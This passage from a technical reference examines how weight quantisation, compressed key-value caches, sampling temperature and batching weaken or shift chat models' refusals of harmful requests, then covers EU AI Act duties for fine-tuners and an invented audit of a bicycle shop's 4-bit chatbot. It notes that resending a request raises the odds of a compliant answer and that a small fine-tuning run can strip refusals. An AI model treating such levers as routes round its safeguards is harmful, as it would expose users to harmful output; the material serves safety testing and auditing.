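| 4-bit integers | 82.3% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 19.0% |

With 4-bit integers, the model followed explicit instructions about as well as before, but its compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11 points. That rise is probably real, since its 95% interval is about 3 to 19 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Compliance with harmful requests from SORRY-Bench rose by only 13 answers, with an interval from −2 to 10 points. AWQ slightly lowered compliance with harmful requests. A team that tested only explicit instructions would have missed the change in deception, but testing on real users' requests, where the model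 fell by more than 8 points, would have given a warning.

Agnihotri and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen3-1.7B. When the model was quantised to 4-bit integers, its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6% of 450 answers. But 42% of the answers were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, up from 3%. The 349 compliant and 189 incoherent answers add up to 538, so at least 88 of the 450 must have counted as both.

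Between 36% and 58% of the 450 answers were both coherent and compliant, compared with 54% to 57% at 16 bits, so coherent compliance may not have risen. This version's score on a programming test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so quality testing would have exposed a problem.

### Korean and Arabic

Incoherent answers also complicate the evidence from other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 315 unsafe prompts in each of three languages. A judge labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. The main measure, the share of safe answers averaged over three seeds, fell sharply for Llama in Korean and Arabic.

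| Language | Llama version | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 16-bit | 15.2% | 26.3% | 58.1% |
| Korean | AWQ | 9.6% | 22.4% | 67.6% |
| Korean | GPTQ | 6.9% | 20.5% | 72.2% |
| Arabic | 16-bit | 31.9% | 21.4% | 46.0% |
| Arabic | AWQ | 24.7% | 11.1% | 63.8% |
| Arabic | GPTQ | 15.3% | 15.2% | 68.8% |

Llama gave fewer safe answers after quantisation because more of its answers were nonsensical or irrelevant. The share of unsafe answers fell. Even at 16 bits, about half its answers were invalid, so the model or the test set-up was barely working in these languages.

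The other two models give better evidence of a real loss of safety. Gemma's unsafe share in Korean rose from 40.8% to 45.0% under AWQ and 46.6% under GPTQ. Qwen's rose by about three percentage points in both Korean and Arabic under GPTQ. In English, neither model's unsafe share rose by more than about a quarter of a point under either method. A team serving users in languages other than English should count unsafe and invalid answers separately, because they need different fixes.

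### Leaving 60% of the weights at 16 bits

The same paper's remedy, Critical Weight Protection, leaves the weights that matter most for safety and fairness unrounded. The main tests kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and quantised the rest with AWQ, with scores calculated from 128 examples per dataset. The table gives the share of safe answers.

| Model | Language | 16-bit | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
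|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

Protection more than made up for the loss in every case, but the Llama results look suspiciously good. The method leaves some weights unchanged and rounds the others, so one would expect the protected model to be at most about as safe as the original. A rise from 15% to 66% suggests that something else changed, such as the prompt format or the generation settings. The paper doesn't report the protected model's invalid share, but with 66% of its Korean answers safe, at most 34% can have been invalid, compared with 58% at 16 bits. Much of the gain must therefore come from the model giving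 fewer nonsensical answers.

The paper also compares its scores with the SNIP scores that Chen and colleagues used in Q-resafe. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 60% of the weights protected, the new scores gave a lower attack success rate on HEx-PHI (7.3% against 8.3%), and SNIP gave a lower rate on Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests (3.8% against 4.3%). The first gap is three prompts out of 300, so neither scoring method is clearly better for safety.

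File size is the main practical objection. The average is 11.2 bits per weight, as in the AWQ version of Q-resafe, and the file must also record which weights are stored at which precision. An 8-billion-parameter model would take more than 11 GB, compared with about 8.5 GB for a typical 8-bit version.

In the same tests, the two 8-bit methods that kept all three models working, FP8 and LLM.int8(), changed the HEx-PHI rate by at most one point. Kaya found no significant change in refusal at 8 bits after correcting for multiple tests, and recommends 8 bits where memory allows. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits, but it reduced Llama's accuracy on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions by 2.7 points. A team with enough memory for the 60% version can instead run an ordinary 8-bit model, which needs no scoring step or special software for mixed precisions.

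## Serving settings that change safety

Two servers can run the same weight file and still refuse different requests. They may store the running conversation at different precisions, sample tokens at different temperatures, or batch different numbers of requests. Compressing the stored conversation can weaken safety the most. One 8-bit setting in vLLM made a chat model comply with 30 of the 99 harmful requests it had refused. A higher temperature mainly makes refusals less consistent, and batching changes very few of them.

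### What the key-value cache holds

Each layer of a model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in a conversation. To produce the next token, the layer compares the current position with all the earlier keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets, then mixes their values in those proportions. Earlier keys and values don't change, so the software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

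Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head uses 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, one token takes

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

A conversation of 32,768 tokens therefore needs 4 GiB at 16 bits, or 1 GiB at 4 bits plus a little for scaling constants. The saving matters most when a server handles several long conversations at once. Five of them would need 20 GiB at 16 bits, which leaves too little room on a 24 GB card for even the 4-bit weights.

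Xu and colleagues describe cache quantisation as a production default in vLLM and two other serving programs. But in their own vLLM test, the automatic setting was a 16-bit cache, so a team using vLLM will probably have a quantised cache only if they turn quantisation on.

### Eleven models with compressed caches

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, on five benchmarks totalling 1,894 prompts. The weights stayed at 16 bits. In the main tests, the software rounded each key and value to fewer bits and immediately expanded it again, which reproduces the rounding error of a compressed cache but saves no memory. The models ran at temperature 0, and WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, judged their responses.

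Their main measure is the share of lost refusals: the percentage of requests refused with a 16-bit cache that the model complied with after compression. The table gives this share on AdvBench for seven of the models, followed by each model's perplexity on ordinary text.

| Model | Perplexity at 16 bits | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 90.3%, 44,985 | 80.6%, 69,767 | 80.2%, 52,878 |
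| Mistral-7B | 5.2 | 15.2%, 5.4 | 17.1%, 7.0 | 80.2%, 138 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.9 | 3.7%, 7.5 | 51.6%, 62 | 85.5%, 94,349 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.5 | 4.8%, 6.6 | 43.7%, 27 | 98.0%, 811 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.8%, 7.2 | 1.7%, 31 | 58.1%, 1,634 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.7 | 0.2%, 7.9 | 0.8%, 11.7 | 91.8%, 2,589 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.7 | 0.2%, 4.1 | 1.2%, 13.5 | 98.4%, 9,941 |

The bit width at which models lose their refusals depends heavily on the model. Gemma kept nearly all of its refusals down to 3 bits and lost nearly all of them at 2. On a small custom set, the smaller Qwen model lost 5 of 18 refusals at 6 bits and 15 of 18 at 5 bits. A width that is safe for one model therefore can't be assumed safe for another, even in the same family.

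Adding up to 8,192 tokens of unrelated text before the harmful request did not consistently worsen results. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 did not either, and it changed the average share of lost refusals by less than five percentage points in the four models tested.

### Whether perplexity gives a warning

In Xu and colleagues' results, whenever a model lost more than 40% of its refusals on AdvBench, its perplexity also rose about fivefold or more. This mostly contradicts their conclusion that alignment collapses silently because a team watching only perplexity would miss it. One version of Qwen had a perplexity of 44,985, so it could barely predict ordinary text, and no team would deploy it.

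The paper's main example of a silent failure is Mistral-7B at 4 bits. Its perplexity rose by only 3%, but it began to comply with 50 (15.2%) of the 328 requests it had refused before compression. It also began to refuse 44 requests it had complied with. Compression therefore mainly changed which requests Mistral refused, since the total fell only from 328 to 322 of 520. Among all the versions whose perplexity rose by 5% or less, the largest net fall in refusals on AdvBench was 3.4 points, for Yi-1.5-9B at 4 bits. On HarmBench, the same version refused slightly more than before.

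The Qwen results also raise doubts about the labels. With a 4-bit cache, the judge recorded refusals for only 10% of the AdvBench requests but for 97% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. A model is unlikely to refuse harmless questions while helping with crimes, so many of the answers were probably nonsense that the judge labelled differently depending on the question. Human annotators, who counted nonsense as refusal, reportedly found almost the same rate of lost refusals for Qwen as the judge did. However, they labelled only 200 answers across four models, and the 1.0% rate reported for Llama would need about 100 refusals from that model alone, so the human rates can't all be direct counts.

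The stronger warning comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5-7B on real serving software, vLLM. They used an RTX 3090, which is a consumer card, 100 AdvBench requests, and vLLM's two 8-bit floating-point cache formats.

| Cache format | Requests refused | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 99 | – |
| FP8 E4M3 | 93 | 7 of 99 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 69 | 30 of 99 |

With 8-bit integers, the same model had lost only 0.2% of its refusals on the full AdvBench set. The floating-point formats do worse because their steps grow with the size of the number. Between 64 and 128, E4M3 can represent only multiples of 8 and E5M2 only multiples of 16, while an integer grid covering −127 to 127 has a step of 1 throughout. Two "8-bit" settings can therefore affect a model quite differently if its keys contain very large numbers.

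### Channels and outliers

The proposed explanation extends the rounding example from the start of this reference, in which one large weight ruined the precision of its neighbours. Each position in a key or value vector is a channel, and a few outlier channels have far larger ranges than the rest. If all the channels share one scale, the outliers determine it and the other channels lose precision.

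Suppose an outlier channel spans a range of 30 and a channel that helps the model recognise harmful requests spans a range of 1. If they share a 4-bit scale, the range of 30 is divided into 15 steps of 2, so the second channel's whole range fits inside one step and rounding erases nearly all the information in it. With its own scale, the second channel would have a step of 1/15, or about 0.07.

Xu and colleagues test for this with a measure they call Per-Channel Reduction. They first quantise one layer at a time to find the layer where rounding loses the most refusals. At that layer, they compare a shared scale with a separate scale for each channel:

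PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale)

Gemma's PCR was 100%, so separate scales prevented all the damage at that layer. Qwen2.5-7B's was 54.5%, which the paper interprets as a sign that some safety-related channels are themselves outliers. Finer scales help such channels less because the shared scale already fits them.

The explanation is plausible, but one part of it is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Xu and colleagues write there that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the model's activations as a whole. In their derivation, this factor is 1/α, where α is the signal strength per dimension in the safety-related directions divided by the average over all directions. They assume an α between 0.001 and 0.01 because it would fit their results. Qwen's result may also have a simpler explanation, because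 rounding the first layer badly damaged the whole model, including its refusals.

### The remedy and its cost

Neither of the two repairs needs retraining. One keeps the most sensitive layers of the cache at 16 bits, and the other gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. The table shows the share of refusals lost on AdvBench under each repair and under KIVI, an existing cache format that gives each key channel its own scale.

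| Model and cache width | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Groups of 64 | KIVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The right repair depends on the model. PCR, together with a count of the sensitive layers, is meant to predict which repair to use, but it predicts the size of the benefit less well. DeepSeek-7B had a PCR of 87.5%, yet KIVI prevented only 22% of its losses at 2 bits. KIVI didn't increase the losses in any of the 16 combinations of model and bit width, so it is a reasonable choice for a team that has to compress below 8 bits and doesn't want to run the diagnosis.

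The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model, and the repairs added less than 1% to response times in a small test with one request at a time. Keeping two of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits enlarges the cache by 21%, from 28 × 4 to 26 × 4 + 2 × 16 bits per channel, because each protected layer takes four times as much memory as a 4-bit one. The paper lists the increase as 7%, which is only the share of layers protected.

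That is still worthwhile for Qwen, but not for Phi-3.5-mini. The prescribed repair keeps 15 of Phi's 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3, an average of 9.1 bits. An ordinary 8-bit cache uses fewer bits, and Phi lost only 0.6% of its refusals with it.

Across all eleven models, an 8-bit integer cache lost at most 3.2% of refusals on AdvBench. That makes it the obvious first option for a team that needs to save memory, though it also lowered Qwen's score for following explicit instructions by nearly ten points. Rounding the keys caused most of the damage in eight of the nine main models, so if the software allows different widths for keys and values, the keys should get more bits. Xu and colleagues tested the makers' chat models with all weights at 16 bits, so a compressed cache combined with 4-bit weights and a fine-tuned adapter still needs its own refusal test.

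### Temperature and quantisation together

The AWQ results in the Q-resafe study combined the effects of rounding and changed sampling settings. Prasad and Pal separated these effects by testing nine chat models from six families at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged 2,000 answers from each of the 161 resulting configurations, about 322,000 in total.

Quantisation had little effect on most models. Going from 16 bits to 4-bit AWQ left the attack success rate the same or lower for seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. A model whose refusals have already weakened in fine-tuning might react the same way, so the results for the other seven give a team little reassurance. The 8-bit versions used GPTQ and the 4-bit versions used AWQ, so a difference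 between them could come from the method instead of the number of bits.

Raising the temperature changed the average attack rate only modestly but made individual decisions much less stable. The study's measure of this instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0 in the vulnerable models. The four models that Larsen tested were steadier, with between 18% and 28% of prompts getting both a refusal and a compliant answer across all temperatures and seeds. Instability matters because users can ask again. If a model complies with a request 20% of the time, someone who sends it five times has a 67% chance of at least one compliant answer (1 − 0.8⁵).

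Whether the two settings amplify each other is a question about their interaction, which in its usual form is

interaction = rate with both − rate with 4 bits only − rate with high temperature only + rate with neither

Suppose a model's rate is 10% with neither change, 13% with 4 bits and 14% with high temperature. If the effects add up, the rate with both is 17% and the interaction is zero. A rate of 20% would mean the settings amplify each other, and 15% would mean their effects overlap.

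Prasad and Pal use their own index to measure how quantisation and temperature interact. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, and they conclude that the combined effect is mostly smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Testing the quantised model at its serving temperature is therefore unlikely to reveal a safety loss greater than that sum, but the test should include several answers per prompt if the temperature is high.

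### Different answers at temperature zero

The same model and prompt can give different answers even at temperature 0. Computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, the 16-bit format that most models use. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.0078, and anything less than halfway there rounds down to 1.

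- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is more than halfway and rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A model computes each activation by adding up thousands of products. To do this quickly, a GPU splits the sum into parts, adds each part separately and then combines the results. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the number of parts depends on the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. A request can therefore get slightly different numbers on a busy server than on a quiet one, whatever the other requests contain. According to the 2025 post that popularised this explanation, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, the main cause is that load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably.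 A different GPU model or number of GPUs can also change the order of addition.

These differences usually have no visible effect, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Gond and colleagues found that answers from Llama-3.1-8B typically matched for hundreds of tokens and then diverged almost completely.

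Yuan and colleagues ran four models on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a competition mathematics test, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve. Small differences have more chances to grow over long chains of reasoning, and the test has only 30 problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 0.94 points, and doing the calculations in 32 bits cut it to 0.13 points.

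In the cache study, Xu and colleagues ran the uncompressed Qwen model again in a separate session, and its score for following explicit instructions was 64.0% instead of 69.5%. They attribute this to low-level numerical differences, but a gap of about 30 prompts out of 541 is large enough to suspect that something else in the software also changed.

### How often batching changes a refusal

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how batching affects refusals at temperature 0, with batch sizes from 1 to 32. In the first experiment, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.51% of automatically scored safety labels changed with the batch conditions, compared with 0.14% of labels on knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in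 behaviour, while most of the others were refusals in different words. This lowers the estimated rate of real changes to about 0.16%, or less than one prompt in a 440-prompt test.

When the test was extended to 15 models, the rates ranged from 0% to 2.39%, or up to about ten prompts in 440. These answers were scored automatically and not checked by hand, so the real rates are probably lower. Reassuringly, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. Models whose wording changed most with batch size also changed their refusals most, with a correlation of 0.909, but the type of safety training made no detectable difference.

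Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. The test found no overall effect, but it could only have detected effects of about 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 changes, 28 were towards compliance. That imbalance is enough to justify a larger test, though the software confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases.

### What repeatable answers cost

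The standard fix is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar tested vLLM's version of this on an H100, using 55 cases in which a label had changed before. The label changed again in 22 cases with the normal settings but in none with the fixed order, which also kept the text of every answer the same.

According to a forum summary of the 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers in ordinary vLLM and a single answer with the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar improvement in SGLang, another serving program, where one group of prompts gave up to 18 different answers in 50 trials with Qwen3-8B normally, and only one with the fix.

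| Test of the fixed order | Cost |
|---|---|
| Original vLLM version, as LMSYS reports it | 61.5% more time |
| SGLang, 256 requests, average over two of its attention programs | 34% more time |
| SGLang, 11 requests at once, as Gond and colleagues measured it | 56% fewer tokens per second |

The last row uses different units but is the worst result, because producing 56% fewer tokens per second means taking more than twice as long. Only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all of them slowed down because they shared a batch. Gond and colleagues propose generating text at normal speed, then recomputing recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape and going back to wherever the two results differ. More than half of the requests in their tests never had to go back, and requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check.

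*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes greedy decoding as dependent on the batch, and considers fine-tuning as a way to make the resulting token changes rarer.

A small team has little reason to accept the overhead of repeatable answers in everyday service, because batching changes so few refusals. Repeatability is more useful when comparing two checkpoints, and the team can get most of the benefit by sending one request at a time on the same card with the same software version. The final refusal test should still use the cache format, temperature and batch settings of the live server.

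## Auditing a fine-tuned 4-bit model

A team that tests its live server knows how its model behaves, but customers and regulators need a record of how the model was built and tested to check the team's claims. European law rarely requires that record from a small team, and few teams publish one voluntarily. In one count of 388 model cards, the descriptions that accompany published models, only 41 covered safety.

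Suppose a three-person team at an online bicycle shop in Belgium has one 24 GB GPU. The team fine-tunes an open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of customer conversations. It trains a QLoRA adapter on a 4-bit copy of the model, merges the adapter into the original 16-bit weights, quantises the result with AWQ and serves it as a chatbot.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

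The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. A provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't define when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the result.

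The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. An annex gives a formula for estimating it:

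operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the shop's base model originally saw 15 trillion tokens, the sums are:

- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- threshold: a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³
- the shop's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

The threshold is 500,000 times the compute the shop used. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹³ operations per second would finish the fine-tuning in a little over three hours but would need about 190 years to reach the threshold.

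The estimate is so far from the threshold that its details hardly matter. Three passes over the data would triple the shop's figure. Training on a 4-bit base doesn't lower it, because the annex counts operations equally at any precision. About a third of the operations in the formula compute gradients for the weights, and an adapter run skips most of these. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% anyway.

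When a maker doesn't publish enough for a modifier to estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose model, which is still about 70,000 times the shop's total. Merging the adapter adds nothing to that total, since the adapter's training is already counted. It is less clear whether averaging in the weights of a second, separately trained model adds to it, because under the annex a model's cumulative computation includes the training behind combined weights.

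The test is a poor guide to safety. The 100-example run in which Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals used far less computation than any of these thresholds. The European Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for capabilities and says each case needs its own assessment. So in principle, a company that stripped the refusals from a very advanced model in a short run could count as its provider, even though the indicative test wouldn't flag it.

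Even a modifier above the threshold only has to document the modification, including its new training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It adds that the guidelines aren't binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later FAQ from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, also considers who controls the resulting system. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

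The rules leave a gap below the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that it isn't always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply after a change, and suggests settling this by contract. A team that downloads open weights usually has only a standard licence, which it can't negotiate.

### Duties that still reach a small team

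The Act also regulates AI systems, which combine a model with an interface and other software. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended definitions. A system's provider is whoever develops it and then either markets it or puts it into service under their own name, and a deployer is whoever uses it professionally. The bicycle shop is therefore probably both the provider and the deployer of its chatbot, although it isn't the provider of the model inside.

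The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the resulting duties. These are the dates now in force:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Support AI literacy among staff | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
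| Mark generated content in machine-readable form | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written publications | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | Mainly providers | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Mainly providers | 2 August 2028 |

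Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have also covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union lists refusal training among the safeguards that can keep a system from violating this ban. A team that weakens an image model's refusals by fine-tuning it could therefore have a legal problem as well as a safety one.

The shop's chatbot is not high-risk, but the same model could become part of a high-risk system if the shop used it to sort job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, lists the provider's duties, including risk management, logging,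 data governance, human oversight and registration in an EU database.

Documentation matters most here. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the first provider of a system to give the new one technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the first provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. Suppliers of components must also agree in writing on what information they will provide. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. In principle, this gives the shop a claim on the maker of its open-weight model, but a three-person Belgian business may find it hard to get a large foreign company to sign an agreement.

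Quantising a high-risk system again could have legal consequences too. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider's original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A new 4-bit build that made a recruitment tool less accurate might qualify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. High-risk systems already in service when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

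### What published model cards record

Because the law requires so little of small modifiers, a model card is often the only public record of a fine-tuned model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) gives the most relevant count because it covers only derived models. The researchers collected 562 fine-tunes and adapters of Qwen3-1.7B from Hugging Face and kept the 388 cards that passed a keyword filter. They then used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to identify what each card documented.

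| Documented on the card | Cards | Share of 388 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 331 | 85% |
| Fine-tuning method | 279 | 72% |
| Training dataset | 112 | 29% |
| Safety intent or measures | 41 | 11% |

The last row includes cards that only state an intention, so fewer than 41 may report an actual safety test. The keyword filter probably also removed the emptiest cards, which would make the shares look better than they are for all 562 models.

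*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) supports the same conclusion with data on about 98,000 Hugging Face models of all kinds. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model. The study found datasets recorded for 39% of the models, training settings for 25%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. It found no statements of intended use, which is hard to believe because intended use is a standard heading on model cards. The figures probably show what software could extract from the pages, and may understate what a person would find there.

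A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), looks much more favourable. It found safety evaluations on about 65% of 100 model cards, though often superficial ones. More than 90% of those cards also gave computing requirements, so the sample may lean towards well-documented models. Popularity could explain much of the difference. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded. A small team's fine-tune is more likely to resemble the least-downloaded models.

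These studies cover little about quantised files specifically. The four questions in *Safety Direction Adapter* and the eleven categories in *AI Transparency Atlas* don't cover the quantiser, its calibration data or how the team merged its adapter. An adapter's Hugging Face page may list its base model, dataset, tuning method and licence, as *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) describes. These details are useful, but the base model's name doesn't identify which revision of the weights the team used.

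### What an outsider needs

An outsider who wants to rebuild and retest the shop's model needs the following items:

| Item to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Base model and exact revision | The maker may have updated the weights or chat template, so the outsider starts from a different model |
| Training format and its settings | The outsider can't recreate the 4-bit base on which the adapter learned |
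| Adapter file, with its rank and α | Training again gives a different adapter, and a wrong α gives it the wrong strength |
| Merge path | The same adapter produces different final weights |
| Serving quantiser, its settings and calibration data | The new file has different rounding errors, which can shift refusals either way |
| Hashes of the adapter, merged and served files | Nobody can show that the tested file is the one users get |
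| Software versions and GPU type | A change in the software can look like a change in the model |
| Chat template and system prompt | The model may not enter chat mode, or may lose a safety instruction |
| Decoding settings, answer length and cache format | The outsider tests different behaviour from what users see |
| Test prompts | The new score may reflect easier or harder requests |
| Judge, with its version and instructions | The same answers can get different labels |
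| Training and sampling seeds | The outsider can't repeat a run or tell which sources of chance the team tested |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, so two people can quickly check that they have the same file by comparing hashes. A matching hash doesn't show that the file is safe. The team should also keep the adapter itself, because retraining with the same data and seed may not reproduce it.

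The merge path is easy to overlook, and the block of weights from the start of this reference shows why it matters. One original weight was 0.33, which the NF4 training format restored as 0.308. Suppose the adapter adds 0.03 and the serving format rounds to the nearest 0.1:

- merging into the original weight gives 0.36, which rounds to 0.4
- merging into the expanded 4-bit weight gives 0.338, which rounds to 0.3

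Both routes use the same base, adapter and serving format, and a model card with only the description "merged and quantised to 4 bits" could refer to either.

If the shop calibrates AWQ on real customer conversations, it can't publish that data, but it can still record a hash of the sample, describe it, and show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Calibrating on a public text sample avoids the problem.

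Answer length matters because some models open with a warning and then comply. If the test cuts answers off after 50 tokens, the judge may receive only the warning and label the answer safe.

The best protection against errors by the judge is to save every answer with its label, so that an outsider can relabel the text without rerunning the model. Kadadekar flags a result for review when the refusal rates from a keyword rule and a language-model judge differ by at least 20 percentage points. A team can easily adopt the same rule, since keyword labelling takes little computation.

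### The bicycle shop's audit

The figures in this example are invented. The shop reports in its model card that the chatbot gave harmful answers to 18 of 440 test requests, or 4.1%. A business customer that wants to use the chatbot hires an auditor to check the claim.

The auditor first compares hashes. The served file matches the one in the shop's record, but the record also shows that the team ran its safety test straight after training, on the 4-bit base with the adapter attached. The team therefore measured the published 4.1% on different weights from the ones customers use.

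Next, the auditor tries to reproduce the published figure and gets 46 harmful answers instead of 18. The auditor had downloaded the newest revision of the base model, whose maker had changed the chat template since the shop's training run. With the revision listed in the shop's record, the auditor gets 19. A difference of one answer is small enough to come from the GPU or the judge. Without the revision number, the auditor might have accused the shop of publishing a false score.

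The auditor then rebuilds the served file from the adapter. The merged 16-bit file has the right hash, but the AWQ file does not, because the auditor's GPU rounded some intermediate values differently and changed 0.3% of the stored 4-bit integers. This is close enough to confirm that the record is complete. The audit still has to run its safety tests on the deployed file rather than the rebuilt one, because earlier work cited by Kadadekar has shown that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantised.

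To find where any damage occurred, the auditor runs the same 440 requests through five versions, with the live server's chat template, temperature and cache format:

| Version | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 16 bits | 11 | 2.5% |
| Original model, AWQ | 14 | 3.2% |
| 4-bit base with adapter | 19 | 4.3% |
| Merged model, 16 bits | 22 | 5.0% |
| Merged model, AWQ (the served file) | 57 | 13.0% |

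The served model gives three times as many harmful answers as stated on its model card. The auditor compares each version with the next, prompt by prompt, to see which changes are too large to be explained by chance. Between the adapter version and the merged model, the answers to 8 requests changed from safe to harmful and 5 changed the other way. The net rise in harmful answers is 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.3, so the merge may have had no effect.

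Between the merged model and its AWQ version, 41 answers became harmful and 6 became safe. That is a net increase of 8.0 points, with an interval from 5.0 to 10.9, so the final rounding very probably caused the increase. AWQ barely affected the original model (second row of the table), so the format alone doesn't explain it, and something about the fine-tuned weights or this particular build must have contributed. The shop's own checks missed the problem because they measured quality, which is a poor stand-in for safety, and the share of customer questions answered correctly fell only from 91% to 90%.

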